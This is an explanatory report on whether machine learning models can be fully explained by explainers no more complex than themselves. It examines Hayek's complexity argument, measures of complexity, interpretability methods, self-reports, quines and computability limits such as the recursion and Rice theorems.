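# Can a machine learning model be fully explained by something no more complex than itself, or by itself?

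## What it means to explain a model, and how complexity is measured

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such programs recommend music, write code and support medical decisions, but even their makers often cannot say why they produce a given output. Interpretability research tries to explain them. Before the field existed, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a brain can never fully explain its own working, because an explainer must be more complex than the thing it explains. If the same holds for machines, no person or program simpler than a large model could fully explain it, and the model could not fully explain itself. Theorists have since proved results that resemble Hayek's claim, and experimenters have tested explanations of real models. How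 far this work settles the question depends on what counts as an explanation and what "more complex" means.

### What is inside a trained network

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes for pieces of words, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each possible next word.

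The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a convenient extra property. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, so that after layer $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text, $a_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention module, which mainly moves information between word positions, and $m_k$ is the contribution of a block that transforms the information at each position separately.

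An automatic procedure sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on the training examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Anyone who has the file of weights can inspect every number in it and rerun every computation. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, reported that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers) and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. They pointed out that publishing all the operations and parameters would always be a "perfectly complete" explanation, though hardly one that a person could understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean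 to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, which anyone can inspect just as easily, but nobody can tell from them how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, in which an information-processing system can be described by its goal, its algorithm, or the physical implementation of that algorithm. The weights specify nearly everything about the implementation, but people who ask for an explanation usually want the goal or the algorithm, in a form that compresses the details. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file of the weights is shorter than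 the weights but probably no easier to understand.

### The explainer and the explanation

The target model is the trained network being explained. The explainer is the person, program or model that explains it, and the explanation is what the explainer produces, such as a text, a set of scores, a simpler model or a diagram of a mechanism. The words "explainer" and "explanation" are so similar that people confuse them in arguments.

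This report calls Hayek's claim that an explainer must be more complex than the model it explains the complexity-gap argument. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a version of a different claim, that the explanation itself must be as complex as the model. Its Complexity Gap Theorem states that any explanation simpler than the function a model computes must differ from that function on some input. Rao defines an explanation as a function with the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the model, close to it in behaviour and simple enough for people to interpret. The theorem applies regardless of who or what produced the explanation.

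The complexity of an explanation doesn't determine the complexity of the explainer that produces it, or vice versa. A three-line program can print all of a model's weights, so a trivial explainer can produce an explanation as complex as the model. Conversely, a team of mathematicians might study a huge table of numbers for a year and find a single short formula that generates it. So a proof that faithful explanations must be long puts no lower limit on the complexity of an explainer that can consult the model while it works. Proving that some explainer is too simple for the job would also leave open how long the explanation has to be.

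### What a model computes and how it computes it

Two devices each accept any whole number below 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) and report whether it is prime. One uses a lookup table with a stored yes or no for every number. The other runs a one-line rule that answers yes if the number is at least 2 and no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The devices agree on every input, so "It reports whether the number is prime" correctly describes what both of them compute. "It tries one divisor after another" correctly describes how the rule-based device computes its answer, but it is false of the table.

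Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between behavioural interpretability, which studies a model's input-output pairs, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the activations and parameters that produce those outputs. They warn that two models with identical behaviour may work in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut. Models that agree on every possible input would never give different outputs, but in practice testers see only a finite sample, and a shortcut that works on the sample may fail outside it.

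An explanation can match what a model does without matching how the model does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" for an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatory faithfulness" for one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer.

*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, discusses a case where the difference matters in practice. Researchers fooled CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by sticking written labels on objects. For example, CLIP identified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. A method that highlights the influential part of the picture would correctly point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which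 made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

### How much an explanation covers

A local explanation deals with a model's behaviour on or near one input, and a global explanation with its behaviour on all inputs. For example, a local explanation of why the prime-number devices answer "no" to 91 is that 7 divides it. This is true and short, but useless for 97. LIME, a widely used method, produces local explanations of networks. It makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input, as a straight line approximates a curve near one point. Rao shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in their region. Kästner and Crook object that no number of local explanations is enough to show how the whole system works or what it will do in new circumstances.

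A complete explanation of a model contains enough information to recover the model's behaviour on every input. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines this precisely for models whose outputs involve chance. A fixed interpreting program must be able to compute the probability of each output, to any desired precision, from the explanation and an input. Without that requirement, a serial number would count as an explanation because it identifies the model, even though it doesn't describe the model's behaviour. Because people can read and remember only a limited amount of text, Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary, but not sufficient, for human understanding. They advise giving up completeness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

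"Complete" also has a narrower meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a test in which a researcher picks one behaviour, then takes every internal variable the explanation leaves out and replaces it with a value drawn from a baseline.

If the behaviour persists, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the explanation approximately complete for that behaviour. An explanation can pass this test and still contain redundant parts, but trimming it to the minimum may remove something that matters only on rare inputs.

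*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reviews earlier experiments that had mixed results on whether short explanations serve people better. Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of the truth an explanation of a recommendation system contained, and found that fuller explanations helped people understand the system accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that longer explanations of a model of house prices made it harder for people to work out what the model would predict. Gilpin and colleagues warn about judging explanations by readers' approval, since readers tend to prefer simple explanations and may end up with merely persuasive ones.

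### Four measures of complexity

The easiest measure of a model's complexity is its number of parameters. A straight line, $y = ax + b$, has two, and ResNet has about 50 million. A model can have far more parameters than its task requires. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, to around 100,000 free parameters, but could not readily go lower. The compressed networks were no easier to understand than the originals.

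Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function. For a function $g$ and a universal computer $U$,

$$K(g) = \min\{|p| : U(p,x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language shifts the value by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but any working program gives an upper bound.

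Computing time is the number of elementary steps a program takes to get from input to output. It can be enormous even when the program is short. For example, a few lines of code can calculate the trillionth digit of π, but only after a very long calculation.

The remaining measure, the number of states a system can tell apart, comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication, where it is called variety. A thermostat that registers only "too cold" and "warm enough" distinguishes two states, and a thermometer with a hundred marks distinguishes a hundred. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a system can model something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. Hayek thought about minds in a similar way, holding that perceiving consists in responding differently to different classes of events.

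Applied to the two prime-number devices, the measures disagree.

| Measure | Lookup table | One-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 1,048,576 | none |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the function | a few hundred bits at most | the same |
| Steps for one answer | one look-up | up to 1,022 trial divisions |
| Working states | about a million (the number) | up to about a billion (the number and the current divisor) |

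The table is far more complex by number of stored values, but the rule is more complex by computing time and working states. Their Kolmogorov complexity is the same, because it is a property of the function and both compute the same function. The claim that an explainer must be more complex than what it explains therefore has no definite meaning until someone picks a measure. The example also shows that a very large object can have a very short complete explanation. The one-line rule recovers every entry of the table without violating Rao's theorem, because the function behind the table is simple.

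Most tables have no program much shorter than the table itself. A table with 1,048,576 yes-or-no entries can be filled in $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways, and Rao counts at most $2^{k+1}-1$ functions that have a program of $k$ bits or fewer. Fewer than one table in $2^{48{,}575}$ therefore has a program of one million bits or fewer, and a program of one million bits is less than 5 percent shorter than the table.

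Trained networks must fall between the primes and the coin tosses in compressibility, since they pick up regularities from their data. Lillicrap and Kording use two games as reference points. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody has found a compact set of rules that plays well. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be at least as hard to compress as Go, because they store so many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. This is a plausible guess about a network's knowledge as a whole, but particular parts may still have short explanations.

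### Who or what does the explaining

The explainers used in experiments vary in size relative to the target model. Some are small programs that produce simple summaries. Feature attribution, the most common case, scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Other explainers are large models, such as language models that write descriptions of what is inside another network, and these can match or exceed the target model on any of the four measures.

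The target model can also explain itself through self-reports, which are statements about its behaviour, reasons or internal states. The explainer is then exactly as complex as the target, and Hayek thought a full explanation was impossible in that case. Even so, with suitable prompting or training, a model interpreting itself might reach internal variables that nobody could reliably recover by studying its behaviour from outside. Barez and colleagues call this the "privileged access hypothesis" and list it among the field's working assumptions that still lack rigorous proof.

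## Hayek's argument that a mind cannot explain its equal

Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, traces *The Sensory Order* to a manuscript that Hayek wrote as a law student in 1920. In it, the brain is a network of nerve fibres that sorts incoming impulses. Two outside events seem the same to a person if they set off the same further impulses, and an impulse's meaning depends on which others it can trigger. Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, reads Hayek as an early connectionist, someone who thinks intelligence comes from many simple units with adjustable connections, as in today's neural networks. According to Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron, valued *The Sensory Order* in 1958 for suggesting what researchers should look for.

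In the book's last chapter, Hayek argues from three premises that explanation has limits. Explaining something means building a model of it. Building a model is a kind of classification. And anything that classifies must be more complex than the objects it classifies.

### From explaining to sorting

According to Hayek, a person explains a set of events by building a model of them in the brain. The model consists of parts whose behaviour the brain already knows, arranged as the events are arranged, and it reproduces their combined result. With this model, the person can say which elements of the situation the result depended on and how it would have changed if one of them had been different.

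Hayek thought that the usual talk of models in the brain took the models' parts for granted. A mechanical model works because its builder knows how springs and gears behave. The brain has only impulses, and in Hayek's theory an impulse's class depends on what it triggers when it arrives with different sets of other impulses. For instance, an impulse of class A might produce one further impulse when it arrives with *o* and *p*, but two different ones when it arrives with *r* and *s*. When many impulses arrive at once, the network responds to the combination, and that response is the model, so building a model means classifying many things jointly.

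The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies. If that is true, then in Hayek's words "no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind". He found this plausible but thought something so important needed a stricter proof.

### The count

Hayek's proof compares the complexity of an object with that of the apparatus that classifies it. He measures the object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it, ignoring physical properties that don't affect the sorting. He measures the apparatus's complexity by the number of different responses it must be able to give.

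Suppose an apparatus sorts objects by whether they are red, whether they are round and whether they are heavy. Each object has a complexity of 3. But the three properties can combine in $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ ways, so an apparatus that responds differently to every combination needs 8 responses. With 20 properties, the object has a complexity of 20 and the apparatus has a complexity of 1,048,576. The 1952 edition appears to print the number of responses for $n$ properties as $2^{n+1}$, which would give 16 for three properties. The correct figure is $2^n$, but the argument holds either way because both numbers are larger than $n$.

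The same thing happens when properties have more than two values. If colour, shape and weight can each take four values, an object still falls into only three classes, but there are $4^3 = 64$ kinds of object to tell apart. Modelling involves even more possibilities, because there are more possible arrangements of elements than kinds of element. An apparatus that can model any arrangement must also represent how each element would behave in situations other than the present one.

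Hayek illustrates the principle with two machines. One sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must respond differently to many lengths, so it has more possible responses than the object has properties. The other is a calculating machine whose display goes up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to add two different figures and get that result, 499,999,999 ways to get the next number down, and so on. The number of distinct calculations the machine can perform is therefore larger than any number it can show, and Hayek concludes that nobody could use the machine to work out that number.

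### Different units for the object and the apparatus

Hayek's arithmetic is right, but he counts properties for the object and combinations of properties for the apparatus. The second number will be larger whatever the objects and the apparatus are like.

A common unit was available. Oliva shows that Hayek drew heavily on cybernetics when he wrote the book, and one of that field's basic tools was a measure of information that the engineer Claude Shannon had published in 1948. For a set of possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, it is

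$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and the unit is the bit. If the eight kinds of object are equally likely, then $H = -8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits. An apparatus with three two-position switches also has eight states, one for each kind of object, and it also holds 3 bits.

| What one counts | Object with three yes/no properties | Apparatus that tells all such objects apart |
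|---|---|---|
| Hayek's count | 3 properties | 8 responses |
| Possible states of each | 8 | 8 |
| Bits needed for each | 3 | 3 |

The gap appears only in the first row. In general, $n$ bits are enough to represent any object with $n$ yes/no properties, so the count doesn't show that the apparatus must be more complex than the object.

Hayek's sorting machine and calculating machine have the same problem. At any moment, a rod has one length and the sorting machine gives one response. If the machine could have responded in a hundred ways, the rod could also have had a hundred lengths. For the calculating machine, there are exactly $500{,}000{,}000^2$, or 250 quadrillion, additions of two different figures. This eighteen-digit number would fit on two nine-digit displays side by side, and a person with one machine and a pencil could work it out in pieces.

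A defender of Hayek might reply that a mind, unlike a rod, is itself a classifier, so explaining it means telling it apart from other classifiers. Hayek does say that an apparatus for classifying schemes of classification would have to be more complex still. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible devices that answer yes or no to each of the eight kinds of object above, so an apparatus that can recognise every one of them needs 256 responses, although each device has only two. But specifying one of 256 responses takes only 8 bits, and a device that keeps its answers in a table also needs 8 bits, one for each kind of object, so the two are again equal in bits.

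A duplicate is a simpler example of the same point. A second copy of a trained network has the same weights as the first, so it's no more complex, and it reproduces the first network's response to any input. Someone can change one element of the input, run the copy again and see how the result would have differed, which is most of what Hayek required of a model. It's reasonable to doubt that a copy explains anything to a person, but the count doesn't depend on what people can understand.

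### What survives

Part of the argument holds. An explainer needs capacity for more than its model of the thing it explains, because it must also run the model, vary it and keep track of the results. A system that models something else can get this extra capacity from anywhere, but one that models itself has to fit the model into part of its own capacity.

Suppose a system has 10 bits of memory and uses 3 of them to run a model of itself, which leaves 7 to store the model. The system can be in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, but the model can be in only $2^7 = 128$. On average, each state of the model represents eight states of the system, so the system can't hold an exact record of its own present state. More generally, if a system has $N$ bits and uses $c$ of them for other work, each state of its model represents on average $2^c$ states of the system.

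This limit is much weaker than what Hayek wanted to show. If most of the 1,024 states never occur, or if some bits repeat others, a 7-bit description may still be exact. The system can also store more by writing things down outside itself. The limit applies to a record of everything at once, so a system could still describe any one part of itself accurately.

The result for two equals is weaker still. An explainer with the same capacity as its target can't store the target's full state and also do the work of explaining, but it falls short only by the room that this work takes. An explainer that is larger by that amount would succeed. Hayek had claimed that the classifier must be of "a definitely higher order of magnitude" than the object. For a network with billions of weights, a program that runs a copy and compares the results might add very little to the total. (Hayek also held that the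 very idea of a mind explaining itself is contradictory, which is a separate claim.)

Hayek thought we could not get round the limit by explaining one mental process at a time. Each process is what it is only through its relations to all the others, so a full physical explanation of one would require an explanation of the whole. Something similar is true of trained networks. Smith notes that the individual nodes of a connectionist machine get their significance only from their position among the rest. But every connection need not matter equally to every process. If a few connections produce nearly all of a particular behaviour, a researcher could explain that behaviour quite well without the others. Experiments would have to show whether real networks are like this.

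### What Hayek allowed

Hayek, who never said that brains are inexplicable, distinguished an "explanation of the principle", which covers what a whole class of things has in common, from an explanation of the details of one case. Most people understand the principle of a clock. They know why the hands turn at a constant speed, but they couldn't say exactly how fast a particular clock would run, or where its hands would be at a given moment, before it was built. Similarly, someone may know everything about how water carries waves and still be unable to predict the shape of a wave at one spot on the ocean.

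Hayek thought that explaining the principle on which something works differs only in degree from explaining it in detail, since every explanation leaves something out. Adding detail to a model makes it cover more features of fewer cases, and people can usually keep adding detail until the model is as close to a particular case as they need. He thought the brain was an exception because we can learn the principle on which it works but can't use the same brain to fill in the details.

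The distinction has practical consequences for networks. Smith describes a machine trained to turn spoken standard English into text. Its designers understand the training but not the result, so if they want it to cope with a Welsh accent, they have no systematic way to adjust what it has learned. Smith says they must retrain it from scratch. Developers today can usually continue training an existing network instead, but this is still training, and it doesn't require them to know which part of the network handles vowels.

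Hayek also concedes that his limit applies only when the human brain does the classifying. A brain of a higher order of complexity might explain ours, although it couldn't fully explain itself. People who understood the principle of the brain might, "paradoxical as this may sound", build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted how the brain would act in different circumstances. Hayek compares this to building a calculating machine that solves problems nobody has solved before. The builders know the principles they put into it, so they know that the answer will satisfy certain conditions, but they don't know the answer until the machine produces it.

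Hayek puts "explaining" in quotation marks when he applies it to such a machine. This fits his definition of an explanation as a model in someone's brain, since here the detailed model is in the machine. The people who built it have only its predictions and a general idea of how it reached them. But the concession means that Hayek's argument sets no limit on what people can predict with the help of machines, including about other machines.

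### What commentators make of the argument

Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, calls this Hayek's computational argument and finds it as early as a 1943 essay. Hayek was writing against behaviourists and others who wanted a science of human action without words like "belief" and "purpose". If the brain can't give a complete physical account of itself, social scientists must keep using those words.

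Lewis also points to a tension between Hayek's computational argument and the ideas about emergence that Hayek had taken up by the time he finished the book. These came from the biologists Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Joseph Woodger, who also concluded that higher-level descriptions can't be eliminated, but because an organised whole has properties its parts lack in isolation. If they are right, any explanation of a mind has to refer to its organisation, however capable the explainer is. Hayek's computational argument implies instead that the obstacle is the explainer's limited complexity, which a more complex explainer could overcome. Lewis doesn't call this a contradiction, since both arguments lead to the same advice for social science. The difference matters for machine learning, because only the computational argument implies that a more complex explainer would help.

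In later writings Hayek compared his claim to the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems contain true statements that cannot be proved within them. According to Lewis, this comparison appears in Hayek's work only from 1962, almost twenty years after the argument itself, so Gödel is unlikely to have been the argument's source. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, concludes that the relation between Hayek's claim and the theorem is an analogy or a metaphor, which would not supply the proof missing from Hayek's argument. He also finds it highly questionable to read Hayek's theory as showing that the mind is not a machine, but he thinks Hayek strengthened the case for methodological dualism, the view that the study of human action needs a different method from the natural sciences.

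Writers disagree about that last point. Szafruga (2019), in *The Anti-Naturalistic Legacy of Menger and Mises*, holds that Hayek's theory of the senses gave dualism a sound foundation, and *Scientific hermeneutics* (2008) argues that Hayek's reasoning makes dualism a logical necessity. Vanberg (2005), in *Austrian Economics, Evolutionary Psychology, and Methodological Dualism*, criticises dualism and reads Hayek's approach to human action as thoroughly naturalistic. Politics plays some part in how people read the book. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2013), Hayek's defenders tend to stress the limit on self-explanation and then argue that no central planner could grasp a whole society, while scholars who dislike his social philosophy tend to stress his materialism. These disputes are mostly about what would follow from the limit, so repairing the count would take a different argument.

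The philosopher Karl Popper, who had commented on drafts of the book, thought Hayek had overestimated how much of the mind can be explained. *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013) quotes a letter of January 1953 in which Popper praised the theory as an account of the mind below the level of language, but denied that there could be any causal theory of reason. If he was right, even an explanation of the principle is impossible for reasoning. Hayek began a paper that seems to have been partly a reply, but never finished it.

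### Short training code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording draw a distinction similar to Hayek's between principle and detail, but theirs doesn't depend on the complexity of the explainer. They divide a trained network into principles and data. The short training code specifies the principles, which are the network's architecture, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights. The data are the examples, which supply most of what the network learns. People can look at the examples one by one, but nobody can take in the whole collection. The obstacle is the amount of detail in the world, which an explainer of any size would face.

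In one sense even the weights have a compact description, because a computer could reproduce them from the training code, the random starting values and the examples. But the examples take up a lot of space, and this description doesn't show what the trained network does with a particular picture. The same code trained on other pictures would produce a different network, so the code explains the principle, in Hayek's sense, but not the details.

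Lillicrap and Kording suggest testing any proposed intermediate-level description by whether it lets programmers write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. They doubt that a few quantities can summarise a network or brain the way temperature and pressure summarise the motions of atoms in a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the traces of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events from the animal's whole life. An intermediate description might still predict something limited, such as eye movements, but they don't expect one to work for tasks where the world itself has no short description.

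Their conclusion is a conjecture, and later work on training gives some reason to qualify it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to handle new ones correctly. As this happens, the network's internal complexity typically falls, as estimated by the length of the shortest description researchers can find. The network apparently replaces many stored cases with something more general. This is encouraging for tasks with a short rule to discover, such as the arithmetic problems used in much of this research, but less so for facts about balloons, which have no general rule behind them.

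Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that people will eventually understand a network trained on a large set of photographs. If that is impossible, they suggest looking for a proof that it is. They also allow that superhuman machines may understand such a network even if people never do, which is close to Hayek's idea of a more complex brain that explains ours.

### Three predictions for AI

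Hayek's argument predicts that simple tools will find the general principles of how a trained model works but miss the details. Feature attribution should show roughly what a large model responds to, but its scores shouldn't be enough to predict what the model will do in each case. The flawed count gives little support for this prediction. Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives more, since a short summary can't hold thousands of separate facts. A short summary that let people predict a large model's outputs across its full range of inputs would be strong evidence against the prediction, unless the model was computing something simple.

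The argument also implies that self-reports will do no better, since a model is exactly as complex as itself. The part that survives supports only a weak version of this: a model can't hold a complete record of its own state. A few sentences of self-report would be incomplete anyway, and they can still be right about particular things. Hayek similarly thought that people could use introspection to understand their own mental processes and "in some measure" to predict where they would lead, although they couldn't explain them in physical terms.

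Finally, a more capable outside model should explain a model better than the model itself does. Hayek says only that a more complex brain "might" explain ours, so he treats greater complexity as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Capability is also an imperfect measure of complexity, because a newer model can outperform an older one that has more parameters. A fair test would give both explainers the same evidence about the target model. If the target still described itself more accurately than a much stronger outsider did, the likely reason would be privileged access, which Hayek's count of responses does not include.

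## What a system can and cannot say about itself in principle

Hayek had another objection to self-explanation, which doesn't depend on his count of properties and responses. "The whole idea of the mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction", he wrote. To explain why we reach one conclusion and not another, we would have to know the physical conditions under which we would have reached a different one. We would have to act on some knowledge while having further knowledge about what determined it. He also thought that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world could never be finished, because it would have to include a picture of how the mind makes pictures, which would have to include a picture of that, and so on.

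Computer programs show that a complete description of a system doesn't have to contain a full second copy of itself, so this regress isn't fatal.

### Programs that print themselves

A quine is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a two-line example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
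print(s%s)
```

The first line stores some text under the name `s`. The text is a pattern for the whole program, with one gap marked by `%r`. In the pattern, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the stored text, in quotation marks and written as a programmer would type it, and prints the result. The filled gap completes the first line of the program, and the rest of the pattern supplies the second.

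The program uses the stored text twice, once as a pattern and once as the material it copies into that pattern. The pattern has a gap where a copy of itself would have to go, and the copying step fills the gap, so there is no endless series of copies within copies. The stored text is 19 characters long as typed, and the whole program is 36, counting the line break.

A program can also do other things with its own text. If both lines say `print(len(...))` instead of `print(...)`, the program prints 46, which is the number of characters in the new version. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any task a program can carry out. The lecture notes *self reference* state his recursion theorem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. For any machine $A$ that takes a program's text and an input $w$, there is a machine $R$ such that,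 for every $w$,

$$R(w) = A(\langle R \rangle, w),$$

where $\langle R \rangle$ is the full text of $R$. If $A$ searches programs for errors, $R$ searches itself for errors. If $A$ runs programs step by step, $R$ can run itself.

Another set of notes, *Recursion Theorem*, states the result informally as "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description." Strictly, the theorem is that a suitable $R$ exists for each task. It doesn't guarantee that every existing program has access to its own text, so a particular language model may still be unable to produce its weights.

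A program can therefore describe itself completely without contradiction, though it may still be far from understanding itself. The two-line program prints its entire text but can't answer any questions about it. A program can get closer to what Hayek wanted by changing one instruction in a copy of itself, running the copy and comparing the results. In this way it can find out under what conditions it would have reached a different conclusion. But for a very large program, the record of these experiments might be as hard to read as the program itself.

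### Doing the opposite

Self-prediction runs into a limit that self-description avoids. Suppose someone has a program $P$ that takes the text of any yes-or-no program and an input, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether the answer will be yes (1) or no (0). By the recursion theorem, a programmer can then write a contrary program $C$ that obtains its own text, runs $P$ on it, and gives the opposite answer:

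$$C(x) = 1 - P(\langle C \rangle, x).$$

If $P$ is right about $C$, then $P(\langle C \rangle, x) = C(x)$, and the equation gives $P(\langle C \rangle, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is neither yes nor no. So no such $P$ exists. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) uses this construction to show that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine accepts the input. The construction is a form of the diagonal argument, which is named after an older version. That version lists programs as the rows of a table and inputs as the columns, then builds the contrary program by reversing the diagonal entries.

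A system instructed to predict its next answer in writing and then give the opposite answer will always predict wrongly, however much it knows about itself. An observer who knows the instruction and reads the prediction can easily tell what the answer will be. Without the instruction, the system might predict itself correctly, as a program that always answers yes could.

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the argument to any decider whose decision process a computer could simulate. Lloyd concludes that no such decider can always know beforehand what it will decide, and that this is why people feel free. Other people may know, however. At a restaurant, Lloyd felt that anything was possible until he chose the chile rellenos, but his wife always knew he would order them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues more generally that self-reference doesn't rule out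 one agent predicting another, as long as the predictor keeps the prediction from the other agent until afterwards.

### Why self-simulation rarely saves time

Lloyd's first result allows a decider unlimited time. If no answer within a fixed number of steps counts as a no, anyone can learn the decision by running the process for that many steps. The question is then how quickly someone can predict the decision.

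Lloyd argues that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", using a 1965 proof by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Suppose a general method could predict, within $T$ steps, any decision that a program makes within $T$ steps. A program could then run the method on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, also within $T$ steps. The method would have to predict this program's decision too, but its prediction would be wrong. Any general method must therefore take longer, for some decisions, than the program it predicts.

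Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much effort as making them. His proof doesn't support this, because it covers only some decisions. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million additions, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. A system that found a shortcut like this in its own working could predict its output with much less computation than it normally uses to produce it.

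If a language model has no shortcut for predicting its own output, it can be sure what it would write only by writing it. If it chooses words partly at random, writing it once shows only one possible output. Outsiders can finish first by running a copy on faster hardware, but they perform the same number of steps. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* observes that the predictor needs only a little more computing power than its target, much less than Hayek's "higher order of magnitude".

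### Rice's theorem and fixed networks

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "fire", no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, which are usually easy to check.

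A fixed neural network accepts inputs of limited length and finishes after a known number of steps, so in principle someone could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about a single procedure that must handle infinitely many programs, including some that never stop.

Checking every input is infeasible in practice. If a model accepts 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are $128{,}000^{128{,}000}$ inputs of full length, a number with more than 650,000 digits. The obstacle is the amount of computation, though, and a proof that uses the network's structure might avoid it for a particular property. An agent that runs a network in a loop with unlimited external memory would be more like the programs in Rice's theorem, and no checking procedure could work for all such agents.

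### Measuring one's own present state

A quine prints a text that stays the same while the program runs, but Hayek's objection also concerned what a mind can know about itself at the moment it is thinking. A result from the foundations of physics partly supports him. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part.

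*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains why an observer inside a system can't distinguish all of the system's states. The observer's only record of the whole system is its own internal state, so it can't tell apart two states of the whole that leave it in the same internal state. At least one such pair always exists if the system contains anything besides the observer.

This limit generalizes the part of Hayek's counting argument that still holds. It too applies only to observers inside the system, who can still tell many states apart. An earlier record of a language model's weights stays correct while the model runs, but the model's activations change with every token, including the tokens of any report about them. Even an accurate report would describe only some of the activations, as they were a moment earlier.

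### How much of itself a language model can hold

A language model of modest size might have seven billion weights, which take up 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so a context of 128,000 tokens holds about 2.2 million bits, some 50,000 times fewer than the weights.

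| Setting | Room for a description | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, which produces one token | 17 bits | about 1 |
| A full context | 2.2 million bits | about 136,000, or 0.002 percent |
| An agent with the weights on disk | 112 billion bits | all 7 billion |

The figures assume that the model writes out its weights in full. A description 50,000 times shorter would fit into the context, but an exact description that short is unlikely because weights start from random values and then absorb details of the training data. The activations take up far more memory than the text, but the model can report only what it writes in the text.

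A single forward pass outputs too few numbers to list all of a network's weights, even if one counts every number in the last layer's output. Chang and Lipson point out that a layer with $A$ inputs and $B$ outputs has $AB$ weights, which is more than $B$ whenever $A$ is greater than 1. With 4,096 inputs and 128,000 outputs, the last layer alone would have 524 million weights. Chang and Lipson got around this by training a network to output one weight at a time. The input specifies a position in the network, and the output should be the weight at that position, so many runs could together give a complete description.

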